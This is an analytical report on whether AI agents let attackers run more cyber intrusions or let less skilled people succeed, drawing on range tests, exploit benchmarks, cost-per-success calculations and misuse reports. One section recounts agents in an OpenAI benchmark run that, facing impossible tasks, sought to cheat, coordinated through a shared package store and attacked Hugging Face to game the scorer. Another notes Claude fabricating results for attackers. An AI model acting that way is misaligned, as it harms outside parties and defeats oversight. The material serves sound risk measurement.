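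Liu, Dai and colleagues observed AI agents attacking ranges with several kinds of defence. Some ranges have antivirus software, and some have honeypots, which are fake systems that exist only to expose intruders. In some, another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The attacking agents coped well with the antivirus software. When it removed one of their tools, they could change the tool and quickly regain access. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the networks' logs.

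Software that automatically blocks known tools may therefore do little against such an agent, but a defender who notices the warnings and acts on them quickly enough could still stop it. A security team that noticed the intruder at the start and needed 24 hours to shut it out would have stopped the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, which took 42.6 hours. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would have finished almost nine hours before the team shut it out. An agent can make up for poor stealth with speed, particularly at night or in a company that has nobody to read the warnings.

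Irregular and AISI tested different kinds of target, which explains why Irregular's finding of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets seems to conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network. Irregular's hardest tests use individual, current products, and neither model solved any of them. Zero Energy is a network of many connected systems, with updates missing and one important protection turned off. A network has more places for mistakes in how its parts are connected, and an attacker may not need to defeat its strongest part.

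AISI and Sperisen and colleagues have both called for tests with active defenders. The most useful test would run the same agent on the same network with and without a security team. The difference in success rates would show how much the team protects the network, and the number of alerts would show how much of that protection depends on someone responding to them.

### What one completed intrusion means for each attacker

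A range shows how much human work AI can remove from one operation. A scale effect requires this saving, but the number of extra operations a team can run depends on work the range doesn't test.

The earlier team can handle five targets in 200 hours without AI, at 40 hours each. If 20 of those 40 hours resemble The Last Ones, an agent could attempt that part, with a person doing the full 20 hours whenever it fails. At a success rate of 30%, the average target would take 34 hours of the team's time, and the team could handle about six. At 60%, it could handle about seven. An agent that never failed would raise the number to ten, because people would still spend the other 20 hours on each target.

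This calculation understates the agent's value because it treats a failed run as worthless. A skilled operator could take over where the agent stopped. In the 22-step run that AISI described, the agent had completed about 6 of the 14 hours of work, though the operator would need some time to understand the situation before doing the rest. A partial run can therefore save a skilled team work, but it is worth almost nothing to a beginner who cannot do any of the remaining steps.

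For beginners, the share of runs that reach the goal matters most, and that share changed dramatically during 2026. A range also tests more of the skills a beginner lacks than a CTF challenge does. The agent has to recover from its own errors over many hours and decide which machines are worth attacking. In Zero Energy, it also had to find out whether a route existed. A beginner would still have to state the objective, but AISI's agents needed nothing more, and the $168 cost would not stop many people.

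An attacker still needs access to the model and to the network. Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach a level comparable to the Astra models during 2027. The assumed-compromise start fits some unskilled attackers, because a disgruntled employee is already inside the network and an outsider can buy stolen login details from criminals. AISI's ranges provide the least evidence about unskilled strangers who have no access and no money to buy it.

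AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. If all twelve runs took place in those four days, some must have overlapped, because together they lasted more than 96 hours. That would mean several copies of an agent can work at once without a person guiding each one. But every copy attacked the same network with the same goal, and AISI's staff had prepared that network for the test. A criminal group would face a different network each time, and twelve runs on one network cannot establish what that would cost.

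## Testing many operations at once

To measure scale, a tester has to vary the number of targets while holding human working hours fixed. For example, the same team could have forty hours to attack five organisations, then forty hours for fifty others, then forty for five hundred. If AI removes the limit set by working hours, successful intrusions keep rising with the number of targets. Otherwise, they level off at about what the team could manage without AI.

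Nobody appears to have published such a test, but the nearest studies each include part of the design. Some run agents against hundreds or thousands of targets without recording human hours, and one follows people and agents closely but only inside a single organisation.

### A search through 2,849 smart contracts

The closest study concerns smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency without anyone approving each transaction. A flaw in one can let an attacker steal the cryptocurrency directly, so testers can measure a successful attack by the value of what it takes. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research training programme MATS, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They ran all their tests on simulated copies of the blockchains.

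The researchers' most useful experiment on scale was a search outside the benchmark. They started with the more than 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain in six months and cut these to 2,849 with simple filters, such as recent trading, public source code and at least $1,000 in available funds. As far as they knew, no one had found a flaw in any of the 2,849. In October 2025, they ran a GPT-5 agent once on each.

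The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the agent found two contracts it could exploit. Each success cost $1,738, nearly all of it spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. The exploits brought in an average of $1,847 in simulated money, for an average profit of $109 each.

If the agent had missed one exploit, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost about $2,300 instead of making a profit. Two successes are also too few to estimate the cost per success reliably, since they are consistent with a true cost of anywhere from about $480 to $14,000.

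Still, the study comes closer than any other to showing a scale effect. The researchers had to build the agent and choose the filters only once, whether they searched 28 contracts or 2,849. Software checked each result by seeing whether the agent's balance had grown, so nobody had to read the agent's claims. But the researchers did not report their working hours or compare the agent with a human team. Smart contracts also suit automation unusually well because they resemble each other, their code is often public, and a successful attack pays at once. The simulation had no defenders and started the agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which a real attacker might not have.

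Xiao and colleagues expect agents to probe all kinds of software in the same way. The skills may well carry over, but an attacker who breaks into a company still has to turn the access into money.

The tests on known exploits are less informative about scale. Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, worth $550 million in simulated funds, but the researchers say they cannot calculate a profit because they started with contracts they knew to be vulnerable. The same limit applies to the update in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 newer contracts, worth $35 million, with eight attempts at each, but a real attacker would first have to find those 12 among millions of contracts.

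The money from the known exploits is unevenly spread. Models exploited 19 contracts from after their training data ended, for up to $4.6 million, and two of those contracts made up 92% of the value. The average across all 19 was about $242,000, compared with about $22,000 for the other 17. A test with a few dozen targets could easily miss the few that account for most of the money.

A count of successes can also hide a scale effect. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored one success on the same problem, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus took $3.5 million, because Opus looked for other places where the same flaw applied.

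### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents on the live network of a large university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals each searched the network for vulnerabilities for up to ten hours. The researchers gave the same task to existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising agent assigns work to sub-agents and another component checks their reports.

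The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours and counted only the results from the first ten hours. The version that mixed models from several developers beat nine of the ten professionals on a score that combined the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws found.

| | GPT-5 version | Mixed-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 11 | 11 |
| Valid reports | 6 | 9 |
| Cost per hour | $18 | $59 |
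| Cost per valid report | About $30 | About $66 |

The last row assumes that the agents spent money at an even rate. It also leaves out the work of sorting valid reports from false ones. The GPT-5 version produced almost as many false reports as valid ones.

The 8,000 machines belonged to one organisation, with one IT department and a common login system, so their number does not make the study a test of scale. ARTEMIS never had more than eight sub-agents active at once and averaged fewer than three. For safety, a researcher watched the agents throughout, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. A criminal would not need these people for that purpose, but their presence means that the study cannot show how many hours an operator would have to spend on each organisation.

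The ARTEMIS study shows how an agent can pursue several leads at once within a single operation. When ARTEMIS found something promising, it sent a sub-agent to investigate and continued its own work. One of the human professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

Defenders have reported much larger savings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Taken literally, that is at least 17 times the usual pace. But the company was describing its own work, not reporting an experiment, and whether the speedup is a scale effect depends on how many staff supervised the models.

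### Hundreds of known flaws

Studies that reproduce known software flaws cover many targets, but none of the targets are organisations. The agent reads an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws, sets up the vulnerable program and shows that the flaw is real. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced a system that reproduced 428 of 841 flaws at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw attempted, or $5.44 per success.

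The yield depends heavily on which flaws the researchers choose. The system in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages, but only 54.3% of 230 flaws from a collection covering three programming languages. Using the JavaScript result to predict the yield on the other collection would have given an estimate about 50% too high.

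Results also depend on what counts as success. Showing that a flaw exists is easier than using it to take control of a system. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, requires the agent to take control. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, given two hours per flaw, did so in the intended way for 157 of them, or about 17%.

These systems can finish sooner by using more computing power at once. In *NICE* (2026), an attempt at one flaw took 62 minutes and cost $0.73 on average. A thousand such attempts would take 43 days one after another, but about ten hours with a hundred agents working in parallel. Each agent had its own copy of the files so that they would not interfere with each other.

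An attacker does most of the work of reproducing a flaw only once. The attacker still has to find organisations that run the vulnerable version and do something useful once inside their systems, and these studies include neither task.

### What the $168 intrusion would cost a thousand times

Cost per success appears under another name in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). For a model *m* and a problem *p*, with *C* for the average cost of an attempt and *R* for the success rate, it is

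*v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)*

If the model never succeeds, the cost per success is infinite. The definition covers one problem at a time, which suits an attacker who wants to get into a particular company. An attacker with a list of companies cares about total spending divided by total successes. Suppose an agent costs $168 a run, always breaks into company A and never into company B. The cost per success is $168 for A and infinite for B, but someone who tries each once pays $336 for one victim.

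The table applies the combined calculation to three of the tests.

| Test | Cost per run | Runs that succeeded | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 841 known flaws | $2.77 | 51% | $5.44 |
| Searching 2,849 smart contracts | $1.22 | 0.07% | $1,738 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range | $168 (median) | 100% | $168 |

The smart-contract search had the lowest cost per run but the highest cost per success, because it was the only one that ran the agent on many targets, most of which had nothing to find.

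At $168 a run, 1,000 runs on Zero Energy would cost $168,000 in tokens. This may be too low, because $168 is a median and a few expensive runs can pull the mean well above it. In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), another study of known flaws, the median cost was $1.34 and the mean was $2.79. If the ratio of mean to median were the same on Zero Energy, 1,000 runs would cost about $350,000.

The figure has a more serious problem as a price for 1,000 victims, because all twelve runs attacked the same network. With a one-in-20 risk of error, twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's true success rate on that network at 78% or more. (The stricter one-in-40 standard gives the 74% mentioned earlier.) But even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks, which it did not, success there would show with the same confidence only that the model could break into at least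 5% of them. Twelve successes on twelve randomly chosen networks would have raised that minimum to 78%.

If the model succeeded on one network in ten, 1,000 runs would produce 100 victims at $1,680 each. At one in a hundred, each victim would cost $16,800, or more if agents that find no way in keep working until their budgets run out. In a small comparison of this kind in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents solved fewer challenges when they had to choose targets within a wide area instead of receiving a specific one, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, according to SC Media.

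Even so, the cost of tokens probably would not stop a ransomware gang. At $168 a run, the gang would spend more on tokens per success than SaferAI's average ransom figure of $165,000 only if it succeeded against fewer than about one network in a thousand.

Other models are cheaper still. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token range run as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a low price per run helps only if some runs succeed. Opus 4.6 never reached the goal in AISI's published runs on The Last Ones, so its cost per success can't be calculated from the $85 figure.

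The token bill also leaves out initial access and the work of avoiding or outpacing defenders, which AISI lists among the remaining barriers in a statement that Mathur quotes.

### When operations affect each other

A thousand intrusions would cost and yield a thousand times as much as one only if they did not affect each other. *AOI* (2025) measured how running tasks together affects agents that automatically repair faults in computer systems. When the number of simultaneous tasks in a simulation rose from 1 to 50, the success rate fell from 95.3% to 88.9%, and the average repair time rose from 22 minutes to 31. Fifty tasks at once therefore gave about 32 times the output of one. No equivalent measurements seem to exist for attacks, where the losses would probably be larger because defenders, unlike faults, can warn each other.

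The people in the operation are one source of such losses. *Constraint Migration* (2026) models work as a series of stages in which the slowest stage sets the pace. Speeding up any other stage does not raise output, and if people have to do one stage at a fixed speed, output cannot exceed what they can handle. Suppose that a gang's agents can break into 200 companies a week, its members can check 30, and its negotiators can handle 5. The gang extorts 5 companies a week, and faster agents would not raise that number. A real gang could raise it by moving people from hacking to negotiation, but only until it ran out of people to move.

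Checking false claims takes up some of the same hours. If each claim takes half an hour to check, a person can check 80 in a 40-hour week. Suppose the agents send 200 claims a week and 55% of them are true, the rate for the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS. The checker confirms about 44 of the 110 real successes, and the backlog grows by 120 claims a week.

Software can do some of the checking, but it makes mistakes. In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, an independent rerun reproduced only 36 of the 51 effects that the system claimed. Some of the other 15 may have been real but hard to repeat.

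Documents that the agents steal are worth little until a person or a program works out which ones matter and who would pay for them. The smart-contract test didn't require this work because its agents stole money.

Operations that share infrastructure also depend on one another. If they all use the same servers or the same account with an AI company, one discovery can shut them all down. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids the AI company's monitoring but still needs servers.

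Suppose a gang attacks companies one after another, defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each intrusion, and the first discovery lets them block all later attacks. With 10 targets, the gang can expect about 9.5 intrusions before anyone notices. With 100 targets it can expect 63, and with 1,000 only 99. If discovering one intrusion didn't help defenders block the others, the gang could expect 990 unnoticed intrusions from 1,000 targets.

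The result depends on how fast the warning spreads. If all the operations start together and each take 15 hours, the typical time for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a warning that takes a day to reach other companies will be too late for most of them. But starting them all at once requires far more servers and gives the gang no chance to learn from early failures. A test that ran operations only in sequence, or only all at once, could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the yield.

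Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places. Eight of the ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found a serious flaw that required working through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that every professional missed because their browsers would not load the page. Different models can share a weakness too. The models Irregular tested all solved the same nine of ten web challenges. On the tenth, they kept attacking the wrong system, while a human tester recognised the dead end and tried something else.

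Repeated attempts are less useful when they share the same weaknesses. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten copies of a model with the same weakness may do no better than one.

Weaknesses shared by many targets widen the range of outcomes without necessarily changing the average. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 companies, it will almost certainly break into between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 depend on one flaw that the agent has a 10% chance of exploiting, it will break into all of them or none. Both cases average 100 victims. Society should worry more about the all-or-nothing case, but a test that reports only the average would not reveal it.

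### Attackers who can afford to fail

The same test result can show enough capability for one attacker and too little for another. A ransomware gang that attacks 1,000 companies and gets into 5% of them has 50 victims. If defenders remove it from 30 of those before it does any damage, it can still extort the other 20. The gang loses some tokens and perhaps some servers on the 950 failed attempts. Detection at the end does not matter to the gang either, because victims have to learn of the attack in order to pay.

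An espionage group that wants the plans of one weapons programme cannot switch to an easier target. If its attack has a 5% chance of success, it will probably get nothing, and a noisy failure will alert the target. After getting in, the group may want to stay for months. If defenders have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it has a 54% chance of remaining undetected for a year. If they have a 20% chance each month, that falls to 7%.

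In Irregular's short tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time, which might be enough for the gang but would worry the espionage group. A campaign test should record undetected successes separately, because two agents with the same total yield could differ greatly in value to a group that depends on secrecy.

A gang may accept that hundreds of companies notice its attempted attacks, but any of them could give investigators evidence. The gang's tolerance for detection depends on how easily that evidence could lead police to its members, which tests on a simulated network cannot measure.

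### Seven hundred agents and one target

People can mistake the number of agents in an attack for the number of operations. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests on ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

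Errors in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

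A scale effect, in the sense used here, requires one group to attack many targets. This attack directed many agents at one outside target. An attacker who assigns 700 agents to one company has at most one victim, so the incident doesn't show how many companies those agents could have attacked separately.

Using many agents improved the chance of success against a difficult target. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran risky experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks. This advantage would suit an espionage group more than a gang looking for easy victims.

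The incident is still relevant to human working hours, because no person directed the agents. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. SaferAI halved its estimate of a ransomware group's attacks to account for coordination. If agents can do some of that coordination, the reduction may be too large for groups that use them.

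But the agents also coordinated badly. The coordinator's reasoning mentions too many duplicated efforts. More seriously, the agents believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained each flag, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check. For more than a day before the attack, most of the activity on the message board was about getting around the check. An isolated agent would have wasted one run on this mistake, but these agents could talk to each other and wasted hundreds.

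The investigation also suggests how much reading a large operation creates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A criminal group would not need to understand everything its agents did, but it would have to find the few results worth acting on, and that becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

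### A design for a scale test

A scale test could use teams of three experienced operators whose skill the researchers have already measured. The researchers would randomly assign each team either AI agents or only conventional tools. Each team would have a combined 40 working hours per round, including time spent choosing targets, maintaining servers, checking claims and sorting what they have taken. Researchers who watch the agents for safety, as in the ARTEMIS study, would log their hours separately.

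Each team would face 5, 25, 100 and 400 simulated organisations in separate rounds. The researchers would vary the order of the rounds and use new networks in each one, so that the team could not reuse what it had learned about earlier networks. They would draw the networks at random from a large pool of networks that differ in size, software and security, including some with no known route to the goal.

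Building the pool would be the most expensive part. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to Engadget, so building 400 such networks by hand would be impractical. The tools for reproducing known flaws could supply vulnerable systems for a few dollars each, and software could assemble them into networks. These networks would be less realistic than Zero Energy, so the researchers would also need to test on some handmade networks, or on real organisations that had agreed to take part, to check whether the results still held.

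FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real phones, databases and networks, has a useful rule for such a pool. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems, because an update or a newly published flaw can change their difficulty overnight.

Some networks would have active defenders. Defenders who noticed an attack could warn the others in only half of the rounds. Comparing the two halves would show how much one detection sets back the whole campaign.

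The main outcome would be the number of organisations in which the team reached the goal and identified the documents the researchers had marked as valuable. The number of attempts would be a poor outcome measure because an agent can make a worthless attempt for almost nothing, although *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* counts attempts in its "volume uplift". The researchers would also report computing costs and how many successes the defenders noticed.

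The invented results below illustrate a scale effect. Teams succeed against 40% of the organisations they have time to attack, with or without AI.

| Organisations available | Successes without AI | Successes with AI, no shared warnings | Successes with AI, shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 40 | 18 |
| 400 | 4 | 44 | 18 |

With five organisations, AI makes no difference, so a test with a single network would probably miss the effect. The teams without AI run out of time after ten organisations, and the teams with AI after 110. Going from 100 to 400 organisations therefore adds only four successes for the teams with AI, because human work has become the limit again. When defenders share warnings, the campaign stops growing much earlier.

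If the teams with AI instead had twice as many successes as the others, however many organisations they attacked, but ran out of time at the same point, that would point to a gain in skill. AI would have raised their chance of success against each organisation without letting them attack more organisations. Repeating the test with beginners would show whether AI gives them either advantage.

A laboratory could start with a much smaller test, using the eight ranges that Liu, Dai and colleagues have already published. It could give an operator and an agent one range for eight hours, then give a comparable operator all eight ranges for the same length of time. The comparison would provide a first measurement of how much human attention each additional network requires, though it would not predict the yield of a campaign against hundreds of companies.

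## What known attackers have gained from AI

Nobody has published a scale test like the one just described, but real attackers have already used AI agents against dozens of organisations at a time. AI developers and security companies have published reports on some of these attackers. They wrote the reports to warn defenders, not to measure what AI adds, but the reports help show whether real attackers resemble the beginner with one target or the capable team with many.

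### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated monitoring and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers included only accounts they knew enough about to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI used to divide attacks into steps.

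Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 on the actual or potential consequences. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and tool use. Anthropic (2026) notes that the formula adds the three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. A user who has built working malware but has no known victim can therefore still score highly, which helps Anthropic decide whom to investigate. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

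Attackers' skill made little difference to how many techniques they used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

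These figures are consistent with skill substitution, since a beginner without help would probably know far fewer than 16 techniques. But the study counts the techniques people used Claude for, whether or not they worked. Skilled attackers may also have done part of the work without Claude, in which case the count understates how many techniques they used.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

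The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a shift towards work inside networks that attackers have already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at noticing serious attackers, their share would have grown without any change in behaviour.

The study covers one company's users, and only those whom the company caught and scored by its own method. It also doesn't count victims, so an account with one target could look the same in the data as an account with a hundred. It therefore provides almost no evidence about scale, though it is informative about skill.

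### The scaffold as a sign of danger

Guru and colleagues argue that the scaffold, the software an attacker builds around a model, is a better sign of danger than the number of techniques the attacker uses. Their main evidence is the case of a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to try next.

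The GTG-1002 case shows that counting techniques can miss a serious attacker. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds distinguish dangerous attackers, because the study does not compare the scaffolds of the other 831 accounts. GTG-1002 also broke into government networks, which would have raised its score for consequences whatever method it used. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which is already a scaffold, and their risk did not differ significantly from that of accounts that only used chat. If scaffolds separate the dangerous attackers from the rest, the difference must come from what attackers add to the standard product.

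In June 2026, Anthropic called the scaffold the "more durable differentiator". Three months later, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that free frameworks reproduced much of GTG-1002's scaffold and that several other attackers had used them. A scaffold that anyone can download may still make an attacker dangerous, but we can infer little from it about the attacker's own skill.

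### GTG-1002 and its thirty targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group behind it targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group attacked several targets at once, and its software kept a separate record for each.

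Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, though Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this took. The company considers Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

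Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operator divided the work, which matters for the operator-time formula. Finding and exploiting one weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting data from a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If an hour of Claude's work replaces an hour of human work, people still did about 4% of the work in these examples.

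The table applies each figure to the earlier team, which has 200 working hours and needs 40 hours per target without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Human share of the work | Targets the team could handle |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 5 |
| AI does 80% of tactical work | 20% | 25 |
| AI does 90% of tactical work | 10% | 50 |
| The two examples | About 4% | About 125 |

The same report supports estimates from a fivefold to a 25-fold increase. None of the figures directly measures the hours saved. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The examples don't include the work of choosing targets and building the software. Claude also made several requests per second at its peak, so an hour of its work might have replaced much more than an hour of a person's.

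In an interview that Lawfare quotes, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said he thought one person with the framework could do the work of about ten. That estimate matches the 90% row, but it comes from the same company and investigation. Klein also said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work.

The formula leaves out the time needed to build the framework. Suppose that building it took 400 hours (an invented figure) and cut the work per target from 40 hours to 4. The group would need at least 12 targets to save any time. With 30 targets, it would work 520 hours instead of 1,200, so it would attack 2.3 times as many targets per hour, rather than ten times as many. Someone who wanted to attack only one company would save time only if they could download the framework instead of building it.

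### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security researchers did not believe the report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other defenders recognise the attack. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

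The doubts about what AI agents can do are weaker now that models have completed long attacks unaided in AISI's cyber ranges. Beaumont's objection about missing evidence still stands, because without that evidence outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate or the number of successful intrusions.

Anthropic's original report says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. The company's September 2026 report does publish indicators, though for other attackers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic also conceded part of the criticism, agreeing with outside experts that effective AI-driven attacks still need skilled people.

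Even if every detail is correct, the case does not show that GTG-1002 needed AI to break in. As Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out, state hackers already had the advantage long before they used it. A well-resourced group might have broken into the same handful of organisations without AI, given more staff or time. The case is therefore much better evidence of a scale effect than of skill substitution.

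### Modest skill and many victims

The attacker who compromised more than 600 FortiGate devices comes closer to combining the two effects. AWS found no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices' software. The attacker got into about 15 devices a day through weak passwords on login pages open to the internet. Attackers could guess passwords in bulk long before AI, so this part of the campaign is weak evidence of a gain.

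The attacker used at least two AI services to plan attacks and write tools. AWS says that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. In the later stages, the attacker reached the central system that manages user accounts in several organisations and copied its complete database of login details. The attacker also went after backup servers, which often precedes ransomware, though AWS does not report that any victim's files were locked. There were fewer victims than devices because some organisations owned several.

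Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the demands, most of which were for $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

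If the figure of 17 is right, this person reached more victims in a month than a ten-person ransomware group would reach in a year without AI, which SaferAI's figures imply is about 13. The comparison is rough because the criminal did not have to lock any files, and because Anthropic chose the case for being unusual.

The criminal's level of skill is also unclear. The same Anthropic report says that AI lets people with few technical skills run complex operations, but this criminal had given Claude written instructions with preferred methods of attack. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Klein cited the case as an example of how a sophisticated attacker can now do alone what once took a team. If that description fits this criminal, AI mainly supplied extra hours of work.

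Anthropic described several later attackers in September 2026. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and so paid nothing for the AI. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of the students already had experience from an internship at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

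| Case | Attacker | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Not reported | Possibly 17 or more organisations |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| FortiGate, 2026 | Individual or small group | Not reported | More than 600 devices |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 organisations |
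| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Team including students | About 50 | At least 3 organisations |

Success rates calculated from the table would be misleading. A state-sponsored group trying to break into a particular ministry has a harder task than someone willing to attack any badly protected website, and each investigator may have missed some successes.

An attacker's gains also don't always grow with the number of attacks. An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

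### Attackers between the two profiles

The FortiGate attacker and the hacktivist fit neither of the usual profiles. An unskilled person with one target has to get past whatever protects it. The FortiGate attacker could not fix a failed attempt, but could always move on to an easier victim. Attacking many targets can make up for a lack of skill if the attacker does not care who the victims are. For example, a beginner whose agent can break into only one company in a hundred will probably fail against a chosen company, but could expect about 100 successes from attacking 10,000 companies.

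These attackers also differ from an expert team that lacks only time. AI gave the FortiGate attacker tools and plans that the attacker apparently could not have produced alone, and the same tools then worked on many networks. An expertise test would not measure how many victims the attacker could reach, and a scale test with experienced operators would not show how often a weaker attacker gets stuck.

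Some capable attackers do pursue many targets. Besides GTG-1002, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. Large campaigns are limited partly because a warning about one attack helps other defenders. Rebuilding malware this way could weaken that limit, because a warning helps less if the attacker's tools have changed by the time defenders receive it.

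None of the detailed cases features an unskilled attacker with a single target. This is poor evidence that such attackers are rare, because Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, and a clumsy attack on a former employer would seldom qualify. The 832 accounts could include many such attackers, but the study doesn't count targets.

Attackers also divide the work with AI in different ways. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who had a DeepSeek model search for targets and start attacks by itself. The model widened the search, but the attacker still supplied the most important skill and achieved the confirmed impact through manual work.

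### What misuse reports can establish

A well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. The FortiGate campaign shows that a person of modest skill can use a model's output against real targets, a skill that no CTF challenge tests. GTG-1002, if Anthropic's account is accurate, shows that a group can run agents against several organisations at once while making only a few decisions for each.

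The cases show that attackers used AI, but not what the same attackers would have done without it. Anthropic defines uplift as the difference between the harm with and without AI, and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. Investigators see only the harm done with AI, so they rely on their own judgement to estimate what would have happened without it, as when Anthropic says that a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Experienced investigators can make an informed estimate, but it remains uncertain because an attacker without AI might have used older automated tools, hired help or chosen different victims.

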